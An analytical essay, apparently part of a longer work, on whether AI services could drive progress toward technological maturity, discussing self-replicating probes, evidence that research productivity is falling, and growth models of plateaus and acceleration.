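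Hein and Baxter describe a probe of roughly this kind. Their "Explorer" carries out a mission planned in advance, can make spare parts from stored designs, and might run on software that doesn't meet their definition of an agent. But it would do very badly in surroundings unlike those in its training data. They assign replication to a more capable type, the "Philosopher", which can do original science and work out its own research programme.

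How much originality a probe needs to replicate itself depends on how different other star systems are from ours. Ellery expects their asteroids to contain much the same minerals as ours, because the chemistry is the same everywhere. He wants the probe to be able to learn and form hypotheses, but he also suggests read-only software so that it can't depart from its instructions. Read-only software needn't prevent learning, since a fixed language model can already reason about a situation it has never met, and a probe with fixed software could keep notes on what it had tried. It is unclear whether it could do so for 500 years. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested kept their machines running for six days but dropped their best ideas within hours.

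The probe also doesn't have to do all the research and design itself. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, quotes the physicist Frank Tipler, who noted in 1980 that people could send a probe the latest designs by radio after its arrival. A pool of services at home could therefore keep doing research for probes launched long before. They could send the design for a better drill even if the message took ten years to arrive, though that delay would rule out steering the drill from home.

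Even aboard the probe, several services could share the work. Freitas divides it among 13 types of robot, one of which is partly meant to catch "error and mismanagement" by the main computers. Drexler's services check one another in a very similar way. But his safeguards also rely on people to compare the results and replace a service that fails, and the probe would carry nobody to do that. A probe run by services therefore seems possible, but keeping it within its limits would be harder than on Earth.

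People could also go themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg count a ship with human couples, life support, a large database and a factory as a self-replicating probe, but they reject it as impractical because it would weigh thousands of tonnes and have "a whole host of social problems". For the nearest stars, though, that weight isn't prohibitive, and the crew could supply any general judgement the AI services lacked. A civilisation could do this without a unified agent in charge, though it would need life support that stayed reliable for half a century or more.

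### How far below maturity this lies

Freitas thought his probe would need space and manufacturing technology about ten times better than that of 1980. This was probably too optimistic, especially about factories that run themselves, but it gives an idea of how far the lower threshold is from technological maturity. The probe's data stores hold about a billion bits per kilogram. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom could hold 50 million billion times as much. Maturity would mean coming fairly close to such limits in nearly every field, but a civilisation could send out Freitas's seeds while its storage, medicine and materials were all still far from what physics allows.

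Settling nearby stars doesn't seem to need any new physics. It needs compact factories that can make their own chips from raw rock, a way to accelerate thousands of tonnes to about a tenth of light speed and stop them again, and machines that can repair one another for centuries. Each could turn out to be impossible in practice, but researchers can test most of the solutions inside the solar system.

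Reaching other galaxies requires more research than spreading through the Milky Way. Researchers would have to measure the dust between galaxies, because a tenfold difference in the amount decides whether the fastest probes can get through. They would also have to find out how to make a replicator that weighs about 30 grams and can live on bare rock. Bacteria and seeds suggest that this is possible, but Armstrong and Sandberg admit that there is no known way to engineer the smallest replicators designed so far. Doing so may take discoveries in chemistry and biology. If research stalled after producing a 500-tonne replicator but before producing a 30-gram one, a civilisation could still spread through the Milky Way, but other galaxies would be much harder to reach.

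## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Research could stall if each new idea takes more work than the last. Economists have looked for this effect in the history of many technologies. In the best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research effort in the United States has risen a great deal, while growth per researcher has fallen sharply.

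### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the technology}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}.$$

They usually estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the pay of a highly educated worker. This gives the number of people the money could have hired, although some of it went on equipment.

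Computer chips are the clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. The growth rate hardly changed, but by 2014 keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was.

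For the whole US economy, Bloom, Jones and colleagues use the growth of total factor productivity, which is how much an economy can produce from given amounts of labour and capital. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed by a little under half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. To keep growing at the same rate, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years, which would mean about 200 times as many researchers after a century.

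The same version gives these rates of change:

| What researchers improved | Period | Research productivity, change per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields (counting only research on seeds) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 |
| Corn yields (broader count of research) | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 |
| Cotton yields (broader count of research) | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | rising |
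| Number of new drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 |
| Years of life saved from breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

Research productivity hasn't declined everywhere. Research on cotton became more productive by one count, and so did cancer research until the mid-1980s, after which its productivity fell steeply. In 1985, each clinical trial for cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. The results also depend heavily on whether research is measured by trials or publications, because the number of trials grew much faster.

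The company figures are the least convincing, because a company's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a company's sales shrank, but they still found a steep decline in research productivity when they included those companies.

Some of the extra researchers may have been working on the same ideas as their colleagues. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with research input growing as the three-quarters power of the number of researchers, so that 16 times as many researchers count as 8 times the input. Research productivity then fell by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3% for the US economy, and by 5.1% instead of 6.8% for chips.

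Researchers also work on things these measures miss, such as corn that survives drought. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, acknowledges this but argues that it is unlikely to explain the result. If corn research had stayed as productive as before, the share of it aimed at higher yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95%.

The review also reports that research productivity fell about as fast among German companies as among American ones, and faster among Chinese ones. Results varied across Japanese industries, and the overall decline was too small to be statistically significant. In machine learning, a 2020 master's thesis by Besiroglu found that the number of computer vision researchers had grown about tenfold without speeding up progress. Research productivity was therefore falling in AI too, before AI began to do much of the research.

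### Percentages or steps

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Soon after the working paper came out, the economist Brad DeLong agreed in a short blog note, *Should-Read* (2017), that progress was getting harder by this measure, but asked why anyone should use it as the benchmark.

His question makes an enormous difference for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors per chip by about 3 million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each one was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. By that measure, chip research became far more productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

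What's New Under the Sun illustrates the objection with cooks who invent recipes. If they invent one a year, a collection of 10 recipes grows by 10% and a collection of 100 by only 1%, even though inventing a recipe is no harder than before. The review gives two replies. First, researchers' tools improve as the economy grows. In standard growth models, better tools let the same number of researchers produce more ideas each year, enough to keep percentage growth constant, but Bloom and colleagues found that this didn't happen. Second, people are used to steady percentage growth and want to know what it will take to sustain it.

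The second reply is weak when applied to technological maturity, because a civilisation could get there without growing at the rate people are used to. But the medical results are a good answer to DeLong, because they count new drugs and years of life saved rather than percentages, and these too have fallen relative to research effort. So in medicine at least, even steps of a fixed size now take more research effort.

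### Patents per dollar

Bloom and colleagues measure growth and infer ideas from it, so anything that keeps a good idea from being used looks like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a revision of a 2025 paper, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) try to measure ideas separately from growth. They use patents as a measure of ideas and link them to Census records of private US employers from 1977 to 2021.

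Inflation-adjusted R&D spending nearly tripled over the period, and by the end companies got about 1.5 times as many patents per dollar. Among publicly listed companies, the group Bloom and colleagues studied, patents per dollar ended slightly lower, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of companies.

A patent can protect a trivial idea, so Fort and colleagues also measured quality in two ways. They counted citations by other companies and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both measures were higher per dollar at the end of the period than at the beginning, although breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet and then fell back.

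They also found that, within a given company, a 10% increase in spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link became stronger over time. The growth that patents didn't account for declined after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less easily from one company to another.

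Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* goes further and blames markets, because innovative companies no longer take enough business from less productive ones. If so, a civilisation aiming for technological maturity is in a better position than Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest, because it still makes the discoveries and only has to put them to use. But adding researchers might then raise growth less than people hope. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from EIG, the think tank where Goldschlag works, makes this point about treating AI as an army of researchers.

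Fort and colleagues don't refute the earlier result, because patents per dollar can rise while percentage growth per researcher falls. The cooks invent as many recipes as ever, but their collection grows more slowly in percentage terms. With nearly three times the R&D spending, the total stock of patents would have to grow nearly three times as fast to match constant research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense. Fort and colleagues found that the stock did grow faster, which is evidence against ideas steadily running out, but faster growth alone doesn't show that research productivity stayed constant.

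Weak markets are also a poor explanation for chips. Chipmakers compete to sell denser designs almost as soon as they can make them, yet they still needed 18 times as many researchers. The market explanation is more plausible for crops, since farmers may be slow to try a new seed.

### Papers that change a field

A separate dispute is about whether new work still changes the direction of its field. Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), studied almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a measure called the CD index. Suppose that *f* later works cite a paper but none of its references, *b* cite both the paper and its references, and *r* cite only the references. Then

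$$CD = \frac{f-b}{f+b+r}.$$

A paper that makes earlier work obsolete scores close to 1, because later authors stop citing it. A paper that builds on its predecessors tends to score below zero. Park and colleagues found that scores had declined over time for both papers and patents. They also examined the variety of words in both, which should shrink if fewer authors depart from what came before.

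The formula gives misleading scores when a database fails to record a paper's references. Both *b* and *r* are then zero, so a single later citation gives the paper a perfect score. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found many entries with no recorded references, which a plotting mistake had left out of the original charts. They checked a random sample of a hundred, and according to the article *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did contain references.

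These errors seem to have been more common in older records, so older work looked more disruptive than it was. Without them, most of the decline disappears. Holst and colleagues also found that the errors produce a decline even in a simulation where authors cite at random. In their rebuttal, Park and colleagues said they still saw meaningful declines after making the corrections their critics had asked for.

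*Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023) identifies another problem with the patent analysis. A change in US law allowed patents to cite applications as well as granted patents, but Park and colleagues left out citations to applications. When the paper includes these citations and extends the data to 2016, the number of highly disruptive patents increases after 1980, particularly after 2008. The average disruptiveness of patents could still have fallen, because the total number of patents also rose.

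The CD index is weak evidence that science is slowing down, because its results depend so much on missing references. Even a real decline in disruptiveness might not matter much for reaching technological maturity. A field can advance quickly by building on earlier work without making it obsolete, as the chip industry did for decades.

### Would AI researchers face the same decline?

Even allowing for these disputes, people in many fields have needed more and more research to get the same percentage gain. This doesn't show that discoveries are running out, because we would expect research productivity to fall whether few discoveries remained or the supply was endless but increasingly difficult to find. Nobody can count the discoveries that remain. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but adds that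 people have also become better at finding them. It argues that progress has usually sped up over the long run of history.

These measurements all cover human researchers, so whether the decline would continue with AI depends on what causes it. The simplest explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. What's New Under the Sun reports that a corn plant in Iowa yields about as much as it did in 1963, and that farmers more than doubled the harvest per acre by planting more than twice as densely. Plants need light and water, so farmers can't keep increasing the density indefinitely.

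People have already made many of the easy discoveries, but AI services may find different things easy. This year's wave of mathematical proofs probably includes many that were hard for people and fairly easy for AI. Once AI has found those, it too will be left with the harder ones. New fields can supply more easy discoveries, as the personal computer seems to have done for patents. Researchers can also combine old ideas. Fort and colleagues cite Teng (2025), who found that drug companies are discovering fewer new building blocks for molecules but have made up for this by combining known ones. A model trained on a wide range of texts may be good at combining ideas.

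Another proposed cause is the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, each newcomer has more to learn before adding anything. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones found evidence for this in the rising age at which inventors got their first patent and the growing size of research teams.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could explain. If inventors start at 30 instead of 25 and still retire at 65, they lose an eighth of their working lives. If a project also needs four specialists where one used to be enough, output per person falls to a quarter. Together these cut research productivity by a factor of about 4.6, which is a lot but well short of 41. The real burden could be heavier, since a specialist may miss a connection that someone with broader knowledge would have seen.

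AI services could relieve this cause more than any of the other proposed causes. Every copy of a trained model starts with knowledge of more fields than any human team. Most of OpenAI's October results came from one agent working alone, so an AI doesn't always need a team to reach the frontier of a specialised subject.

The need for more expensive instruments is harder to overcome. Ernest Rutherford's laboratory discovered the atomic nucleus with equipment that fitted on a table, but physicists needed an accelerator 27 kilometres in circumference to find the Higgs boson. Fort and colleagues cite two recent studies in which research equipment and researchers complement each other, so ideas become harder to find when there is too little equipment. AI services could choose experiments more carefully, simulate some of them and design cheaper instruments, but they would still need someone to build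 the accelerator.

Some of the decline may come from how societies organise research. Bloom and colleagues mention that companies may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that governments may be spending too little on basic science. AI services wouldn't fix either problem unless people gave them different work. Ekerdt and Wu argue that research productivity falls for a while as more workers move from production into research, because workers differ in how well research suits them. Copies of the same AI model don't differ in this way.

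No one yet has a long enough series of results to measure how the research productivity of AI changes over time. Bloom and colleagues' method would also need adjusting, because it estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a scientist's salary, which doesn't work when the researchers are AIs. Mathematics may provide the first good measurement. OpenAI's model failed on about 3,600 of the problems it tried for the October release, and these are presumably harder for it than the ones it solved. If OpenAI ran the same model on them for longer and recorded how much computation each further solution took, we would begin to see how quickly problems get harder for an AI.

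## Does harder research lead to a plateau or only to slower progress?

If each discovery takes a researcher twice as long as the one before, discoveries become less frequent but don't necessarily stop. Many people nevertheless expect harder research to bring progress to a standstill. Asterisk describes the popular version of this view, in which earlier generations made the easy discoveries, fewer discoveries are left, and in the extreme case progress may end altogether.

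Some people treat a plateau as more or less certain for a civilisation without advanced AI. The forum user DanteTheAbstract's essay of 17 October 2025, an entry in EA Forum's *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition* (2025), centrally claims that such a future is "one of perpetual technological stagnation". In its main scenario, people decide that AI is too dangerous to build and live on Earth for perhaps another 100,000 years, about as well off as they are today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. "Advanced AI" here means at least an agent that can plan and understand its strategic situation, so it is unclear whether a civilisation with only Drexler's services would have it.

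DanteTheAbstract asserts the stagnation but offers no model of it. The essay notes that problems such as interstellar settlement and managing self-replicating probes are far beyond our current abilities, but the same was true of most technologies before people developed them. It also mentions scientific projects that might take "millennia of cumulative effort" and that AI could speed up. If each would take millennia without AI, 100,000 years is enough to finish dozens of them, one after another.

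### Bostrom's doubts about a plateau

Bostrom thinks a plateau is relatively unlikely, and he considers two versions of it. In one, technology stays close to its current level, which would mean that we happen to live at the very end of the fastest period of change in history. In the other, technology advances well beyond today's level but stops before it fundamentally alters the human condition, for example by letting people live for a thousand years.

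He then looks for something that could make technology level off there. The laws of physics don't seem to forbid going further. The remaining technologies might be too difficult, but if the way forward is a long series of feasible steps, difficulty only slows progress. To stop progress, a necessary system would have to be so complex and so intolerant of errors that nobody could build it by trial and error or assemble it from separately tested parts.

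Bostrom mentions two writers who thought they had seen complexity limit progress. Charles Perrow argued that extra safety mechanisms often make complex systems more dangerous by adding new ways for things to go wrong. Jaron Lanier argued that software development had run into a complexity barrier. Bostrom replies that a plateau would require barriers in biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other technology that could transform human life.

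This answers his question well, but it is a weaker argument about technological maturity. One open route is enough to transform human life, but maturity requires all the important capabilities, so a barrier in a single important field could prevent it. A single barrier could also prevent expansion to other galaxies, which depends on a few particular inventions. The 30-gram replicator is the obvious candidate for such a barrier, since it would be extremely complex and engineers might not be able to test its parts separately.

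Bostrom also asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible at all or only that it will come soon. He asks whether they would still say "never" if researchers had 200 years, or 10,000.

### The growth equation

In a 1990 model by Paul Romer, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so a constant number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever. According to *Draft for comment*, an essay for the website Roots of Progress, Romer chose this form partly for mathematical convenience. The model doesn't fit the American record, in which research effort has risen a great deal without speeding up growth.

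In 1995, Charles Jones therefore changed the equation so that research productivity could fall as technology advances. In the notation of Bloom and colleagues, it becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S\, A^{-\beta}.$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *Ȧ* is how much it rises per year, *S* is research input and α is a constant. The exponent β determines how fast research productivity falls as technology rises. If β is 3, doubling the level of technology cuts research productivity to an eighth.

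Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology gives an estimate of β. For computer chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35%, so β is about 0.2. For the US economy, research productivity fell by 5.3% a year while technology grew by only about 1.6%, so β is about 3.4. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, but only because chips improved so much faster. Each doubling of the number of transistors cut research productivity by about 13%, compared with about 90% for each doubling of the economy's technology.

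Estimates of β for corn run from 4.5 to 7.2, depending on which research is counted. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, reject the conclusion that research productivity is falling, drawing mainly on evidence from US agriculture. They accept that research effort has grown much faster than productivity, but they object to defining ideas so that a constant flow of them must produce constant percentage growth. This is close to DeLong's objection. Anyone persuaded by it can still use the equation to describe how *A* has behaved, without taking β as a measure of how hard it is to have an idea.

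The equation is easy to solve. Multiplying both sides by $A^{\beta}$ turns the left side into the rate of change of $A^{\beta}/\beta$, and adding this up over time gives

$$M^{\beta} = 1 + \beta\, g_0\, R.$$

*M* is the level of technology as a multiple of today's level, and *g*₀ is today's growth rate. *R* is all the research that people or machines do from now on, measured in years of research at today's level. If research input stays constant, *R* is just the number of years that pass, so reaching the multiple *M* takes

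$$t = \frac{M^{\beta}-1}{\beta\, g_0}$$

years. Suppose that technology now grows by 1% a year and β is 3. It then takes 233 years to double, about 33,300 years to rise tenfold and about 33 million years to rise a hundredfold. When technology has risen tenfold, it is growing by only 0.001% a year, which nobody would notice in a lifetime. But the formula gives a finite time for any multiple, however large, so there is no level that technology never exceeds. Progress becomes extremely slow and never reaches a plateau.

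With these numbers, technology in DanteTheAbstract's scenario would reach about 14 times its current level if people kept up today's research effort for the whole 100,000 years. Progress would be very slow, but by the end their lives would hardly resemble ours.

The times depend enormously on β. The table keeps today's growth at 1% and research input constant, and changes only β.

| β | Where the value comes from | Tenfold rise | Hundredfold rise |
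|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Romer's assumption | 230 years | 460 years |
| 0.2 | Computer chips | 290 years | 760 years |
| 2 | Whole economy, if researchers partly duplicate one another's work | 4,950 years | 500,000 years |
| 3 | Whole economy, if they don't | 33,300 years | 33 million years |
| 3.4 | US economy, 2017 estimate | 74,000 years | 190 million years |
| 4.5 | Corn yields, broader count of research | 700,000 years | 22 billion years |

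*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) takes the values of 2 and 3 from the published study by Bloom and colleagues. Both fit the same history equally well. With the lower value, part of the past decline comes from duplicated work, which wouldn't get worse if the number of researchers stayed constant. This assumption is hard to test, but it shortens the wait for a tenfold rise from 33,300 years to about 5,000.

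Slow progress can be almost as bad as none, because the Sun will die long before the 22 billion years in the last row have passed. The equation can also give impossibly fast progress. By one count, cotton research became more productive, with a β of −0.9. If yields were growing by 1% a year, the equation would make them infinite after 111 years. The equation summarises a few decades of data, and nobody should trust any of these rows to within a factor of ten over thousands of years.

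### When research input grows

The calculations so far assume constant research input, but in the past it has grown. If it keeps growing at a steady rate *n*, then in the long run technology grows at the rate *n*/β, without ever levelling off. With *n* at 1% a year and β at 3, that rate is a third of a per cent a year. A tenfold rise in technology takes about 580 years instead of 33,300, and a hundredfold rise takes about 1,270 years instead of 33 million. Even if research input grows by only 0.1% a year, the same rises take about 3,500 and 10,400 years.

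*Draft for comment* argues that even if ideas get harder to find, that doesn't by itself imply stagnation, or even slower-than-exponential growth. It adds that if this growing difficulty were the only factor, progress would have been fastest in prehistory, when the easiest ideas had yet to be found.

Research input can't grow indefinitely, though. In the 1,270-year case, it grows to about 330,000 times its current level. The world has some ten million researchers today, so that would be more than three trillion people. AI services might supply that much research, but a human population on Earth couldn't. Once research input stops growing, technology returns to the slower kind of growth in the table, starting from a higher level and with a much larger workforce.

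Progress can continue forever under formulas other than the one economists chose. Suppose each step adds as much technology as we have today, and the first step takes 100 years, the second 200, the third 400, and so on. Each step takes a finite time, so any level can be reached in principle. Reaching ten times today's level takes nine steps, or about 51,000 years. Reaching a hundred times today's level takes 99 steps, or about 6 × 10³¹ years, which is long after the stars will have burned out.

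More generally, constant research effort eventually passes every level of technology as long as research productivity never falls to zero at some finite level. Critics of research without unified agents often have good reasons to think that productivity will keep falling, but that would cause a plateau only in a loose sense, and only if further progress took longer than the time available in the universe. Whether it would take that long depends on β, which these critics seldom discuss.

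### A shrinking number of researchers

The formula for *M* also shows how a true plateau could come about. Technology stays below a ceiling if *R*, the total amount of research that anyone will ever do, is finite. Suppose that research input shrinks by 1% a year. Research then never quite stops, but all of it together adds up to only 100 years of research at today's level. With a β of 3 and current growth of 1%, the ceiling is

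$$M = (1 + 3 \times 0.01 \times 100)^{1/3} = 4^{1/3} \approx 1.6.$$

Technology would never exceed about 1.6 times its current level, however long people waited.

Jones studied this case because the world's population may start to shrink. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. In the 2019 UN figures he uses, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Growth models usually assume a constant or growing population. Jones assumed a shrinking one instead and got what he calls the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes.

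If the population falls by 1% a year, Jones finds that income per person levels off 60 to 90% above today's, depending on which of his two values of β is used. Even Romer's more optimistic model has a ceiling, at 2.7 times today's income. At this rate of decline, then, β makes little difference. A thousand people working forever would eventually pass any level of income, but eight billion people whose numbers dwindle to nothing would not. Jones stresses this difference between a small population and a falling one.

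Most of the remaining progress would come early. After 200 years of this decline, the population would have fallen from 8 billion to about 1 billion, and nine-tenths of that progress would already have happened. A slower decline would raise the ceiling, but even at 0.1% a year, technology would never exceed about three times its current level. A tenfold rise would be possible only if research input shrank by less than about 0.003% a year.

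Jones also finds that society can wait too long to raise its birth rate. In his model, people have too few children because they don't take into account that their children may have ideas that benefit everyone. A good policy would correct this, and if society adopts it early, population and living standards both grow without limit. But after too long a delay, the flow of new ideas becomes so small that extra children would add little to it, and even the best policy lets the population dwindle.

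Jones doesn't present this as a forecast. He notes that groups with high fertility could become a larger share of the population, that medicine might reduce the death rate to zero, and that AI could produce enough ideas to sustain growth with fewer people. The last possibility matters most here, because research input tracks the human population only if humans do the research or each service needs a person to direct it. Research would therefore be more exposed to Jones's trap if AI services were only tools for human researchers than if they could do nearly all the work.

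### Knowledge that disappears

A civilisation can also reach a plateau by losing knowledge. Jones leaves this out of his main models, but he mentions that historians know of fundamental ideas that disappeared when civilisations declined. He also cites the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that technology in Tasmania had regressed over thousands of years.

Forgetting makes more difference than it might seem to. Suppose that a civilisation keeps its research input constant but loses a fraction δ of its technology every year. Growth then stops when new discoveries only just replace what it loses. If research currently adds 1% a year before any losses, this happens at

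$$M = \left(\frac{0.01}{\delta}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With a β of 3, losing one part in a thousand of existing knowledge each year caps technology at about 2.2 times today's level, and losing one part in ten thousand caps it at 4.6 times. Technology can rise tenfold only if the yearly loss is below one part in a hundred thousand. So the conclusion that constant research never reaches a plateau depends on almost no knowledge being lost.

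Libraries and digital copies make written knowledge fairly safe. Practical know-how is more fragile, because much of it exists only in the habits of people who do the work, and it can disappear within a generation of a factory closing. AI services probably have an advantage here, because their owners can store copies of a trained model in many places, although they would also have to preserve the machines that run it.

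### Abandoned research

Bostrom's remaining explanation for a plateau is that people might decide to stop doing research, or unintentionally create institutions that block it. *R* would then be finite. He thinks this would be difficult. People would first have to become unwilling enough to overcome research's current momentum. They would then have to enforce the decision on every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years. A thousand-year pause would only delay progress by a thousand years, without producing a plateau.

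Bostrom adds that whatever made such a ban possible, such as mind control or worldwide surveillance, might transform the human condition, in which case technology wouldn't have levelled off below that point. This last argument doesn't show that technology would reach maturity, because a government could run a very effective surveillance system with technology far below the physical limits and use it to keep technology there. Bostrom allows that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might choose to preserve the status quo, and that this makes the plateau more likely to last than a cycle of repeated collapses.

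A ban on unified agents is much narrower than a ban on research. It would still need lasting enforcement, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could extend it to other fields. But the ban alone doesn't make *R* finite, and neither does a cap on computation like the one Aguirre proposes. If the cap holds research input at a fixed level, this is the constant case in the table, where progress slows greatly but continues.

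### Instruments that nobody can afford

Research productivity could also fall to zero if the next discovery needs an instrument that the economy can't provide. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued from the 1970s onwards that natural scientists first explore the temperatures, pressures and energies within easy reach, and then need more and more powerful equipment to explore the rest, so the cost of important findings keeps rising. He expected this mainly to slow science rather than end it.

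Particle physics gives the clearest example of runaway research costs. With magnets of the same strength, a circular accelerator's circumference must grow in proportion to the energy of its particles. A scaled-up version of the accelerator that found the Higgs boson would have to be about 2,500 light years around to reach the Planck energy, at which physicists expect quantum effects and gravity to become equally important.

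A civilisation can't always build an expensive research instrument by spreading the spending over many years, because instruments wear out. If it spends 1% of its yearly output on an instrument that loses 2% of its value every year, the instrument will never be worth more than half a year's output. If the cost of the next necessary instrument rises faster than output as technology advances, it will eventually pass this limit. Research that depends on the instrument then can't be done, however long the civilisation spends building it.

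This would cause a technological plateau only if there were also no cheaper way to get the same capability. Nobody knows of a useful technology that depends on experiments at the Planck energy, and astronomers can observe some extreme conditions without having to create them. Economies may also become able to afford much more. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for collecting it relies on known physics. A civilisation that can't afford an instrument on Earth may be able to afford it after expanding into space, provided the expansion doesn't depend on that instrument.

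This barrier also seems the least affected by the choice between services and a unified agent. An agent might find a cleverer experiment, but it would still have to pay for the same magnets. If no intelligence can avoid the cost, any technology that depends on paying it probably isn't feasible, and technological maturity doesn't require it.

### An economy-wide index and a single invention

The very long times in the table are about *A*, which in the studies of the whole economy is total factor productivity. Economists can't observe this directly, so, as *Draft for comment* explains, they measure output, subtract what they can attribute to labour and capital, and count the rest as technology. But the rest includes much besides inventions. A reader commenting on the essay argues that Venezuela's productivity fell because its institutions got worse, not because it lost a lot of ideas.

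The index also rises very little even when a particular technology improves greatly. If US technology grew by about 1.6% a year from 1930 to 2015, the index rose less than fourfold. In those 85 years, engineers developed nuclear reactors, jet airliners, communications satellites and DNA sequencers. A tenfold rise would therefore be an enormous change, and a civilisation could acquire a great deal of the technology for expanding into space well before reaching it.

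The equation gives very different answers when applied to one field at a time. Suppose that research on chips had stayed at its 2014 level, with β at 0.2 and growth starting at 35% a year. The number of transistors on a chip would then have risen tenfold in about eight years and a hundredfold in about 22. This growth couldn't continue for long either, because transistors can't be smaller than atoms, a limit the equation leaves out. Still, the example shows that the figure of 33,300 years for the whole economy is a poor guide to the prospects of any one technology.

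A self-replicating probe depends on particular fields, such as compact factories, propulsion and machines that repair one another, and nobody has measured β for any of them. Freitas estimated that his probe needs technology ten times better than that of 1980, but how long that would take depends on what "ten times better" means. A tenfold rise in the economy-wide index would take tens of thousands of years with a constant research effort, whereas chips improved tenfold in less than seven years.

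## Could AI services make up for the falling productivity of research?

If research input stays constant and β is about 3, a tenfold rise in economy-wide technology takes tens of thousands of years. Constant input is a natural assumption for human researchers, who take about 25 years to raise and educate and whose number may soon fall. AI services can multiply much faster, because a company that has trained a model can start another copy within minutes. The number of copies depends on how many chips the company can buy and power. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI.

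### When growth speeds up

In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy uses an imaginary staircase to explain what this could do. Each step up multiplies the energy a civilisation can use by ten, and each takes twice as much research as the one before. If humans do the research and their number doubles every century, they climb one step a century. If robots do the research instead, and each step lets the civilisation build ten times as many of them, then ten times as many workers share twice as much work, and each step takes a fifth as long as the last. If the first step takes a century, the second takes 20 years and the third takes four. Progress would still speed up if each step allowed only four times as many robots, but it would slow down if each step allowed less than twice as many.

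The growth equation gives the same condition. Suppose that research input rises with technology as $A^{\theta}$, so a 1% rise in technology brings about θ% more research input. The same 1% rise cuts research productivity by about β%. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to

$$A^{\theta-\beta}.$$

Growth accelerates if θ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if θ is smaller. Even a θ well below β shortens the wait a great deal. With a β of 3 and current growth of 1% a year, the times are:

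| θ | Growth | Tenfold rise | Hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slows | 33,300 years | 33 million years |
| 1 | slows | 4,950 years | 500,000 years |
| 2 | slows | 900 years | 9,900 years |
| 3 | stays constant | 230 years | 460 years |
| 4 | accelerates | 90 years | 99 years |

In the last row, the equation makes technology infinite after 100 years. That can't happen, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the acceleration first.

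Clancy's staircase simplifies a model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In one case they consider, machines do all the research while people still make the goods. The stock of machines then grows roughly in step with technology, which corresponds to a θ of 1, so growth explodes only if β is below 1. Computer chips, with a β of about 0.2, would meet that condition, but the US economy as a whole, with a β of about 3, would not. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing. AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, because it can take in far more existing knowledge than a person can, but "it would not change what is in the pond."

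θ could be much higher than 1, though. If researchers were simply made of transistors, growth of 35% a year in chips against 1.6% in the economy's technology would imply a θ of about 22, far above any of the estimates of β.

Research input could grow even without new technology, if machines can build more machines, chips and power stations. Suppose it grew by 10% a year until a civilisation was using all the Sun's energy, about 20 trillion times what humanity uses now. This would take about 300 years, and with a β of 3, technology would rise about 18,000-fold. That figure is not a credible forecast, but the calculation suggests that a shortage of artificial researchers is unlikely to hold a civilisation back.

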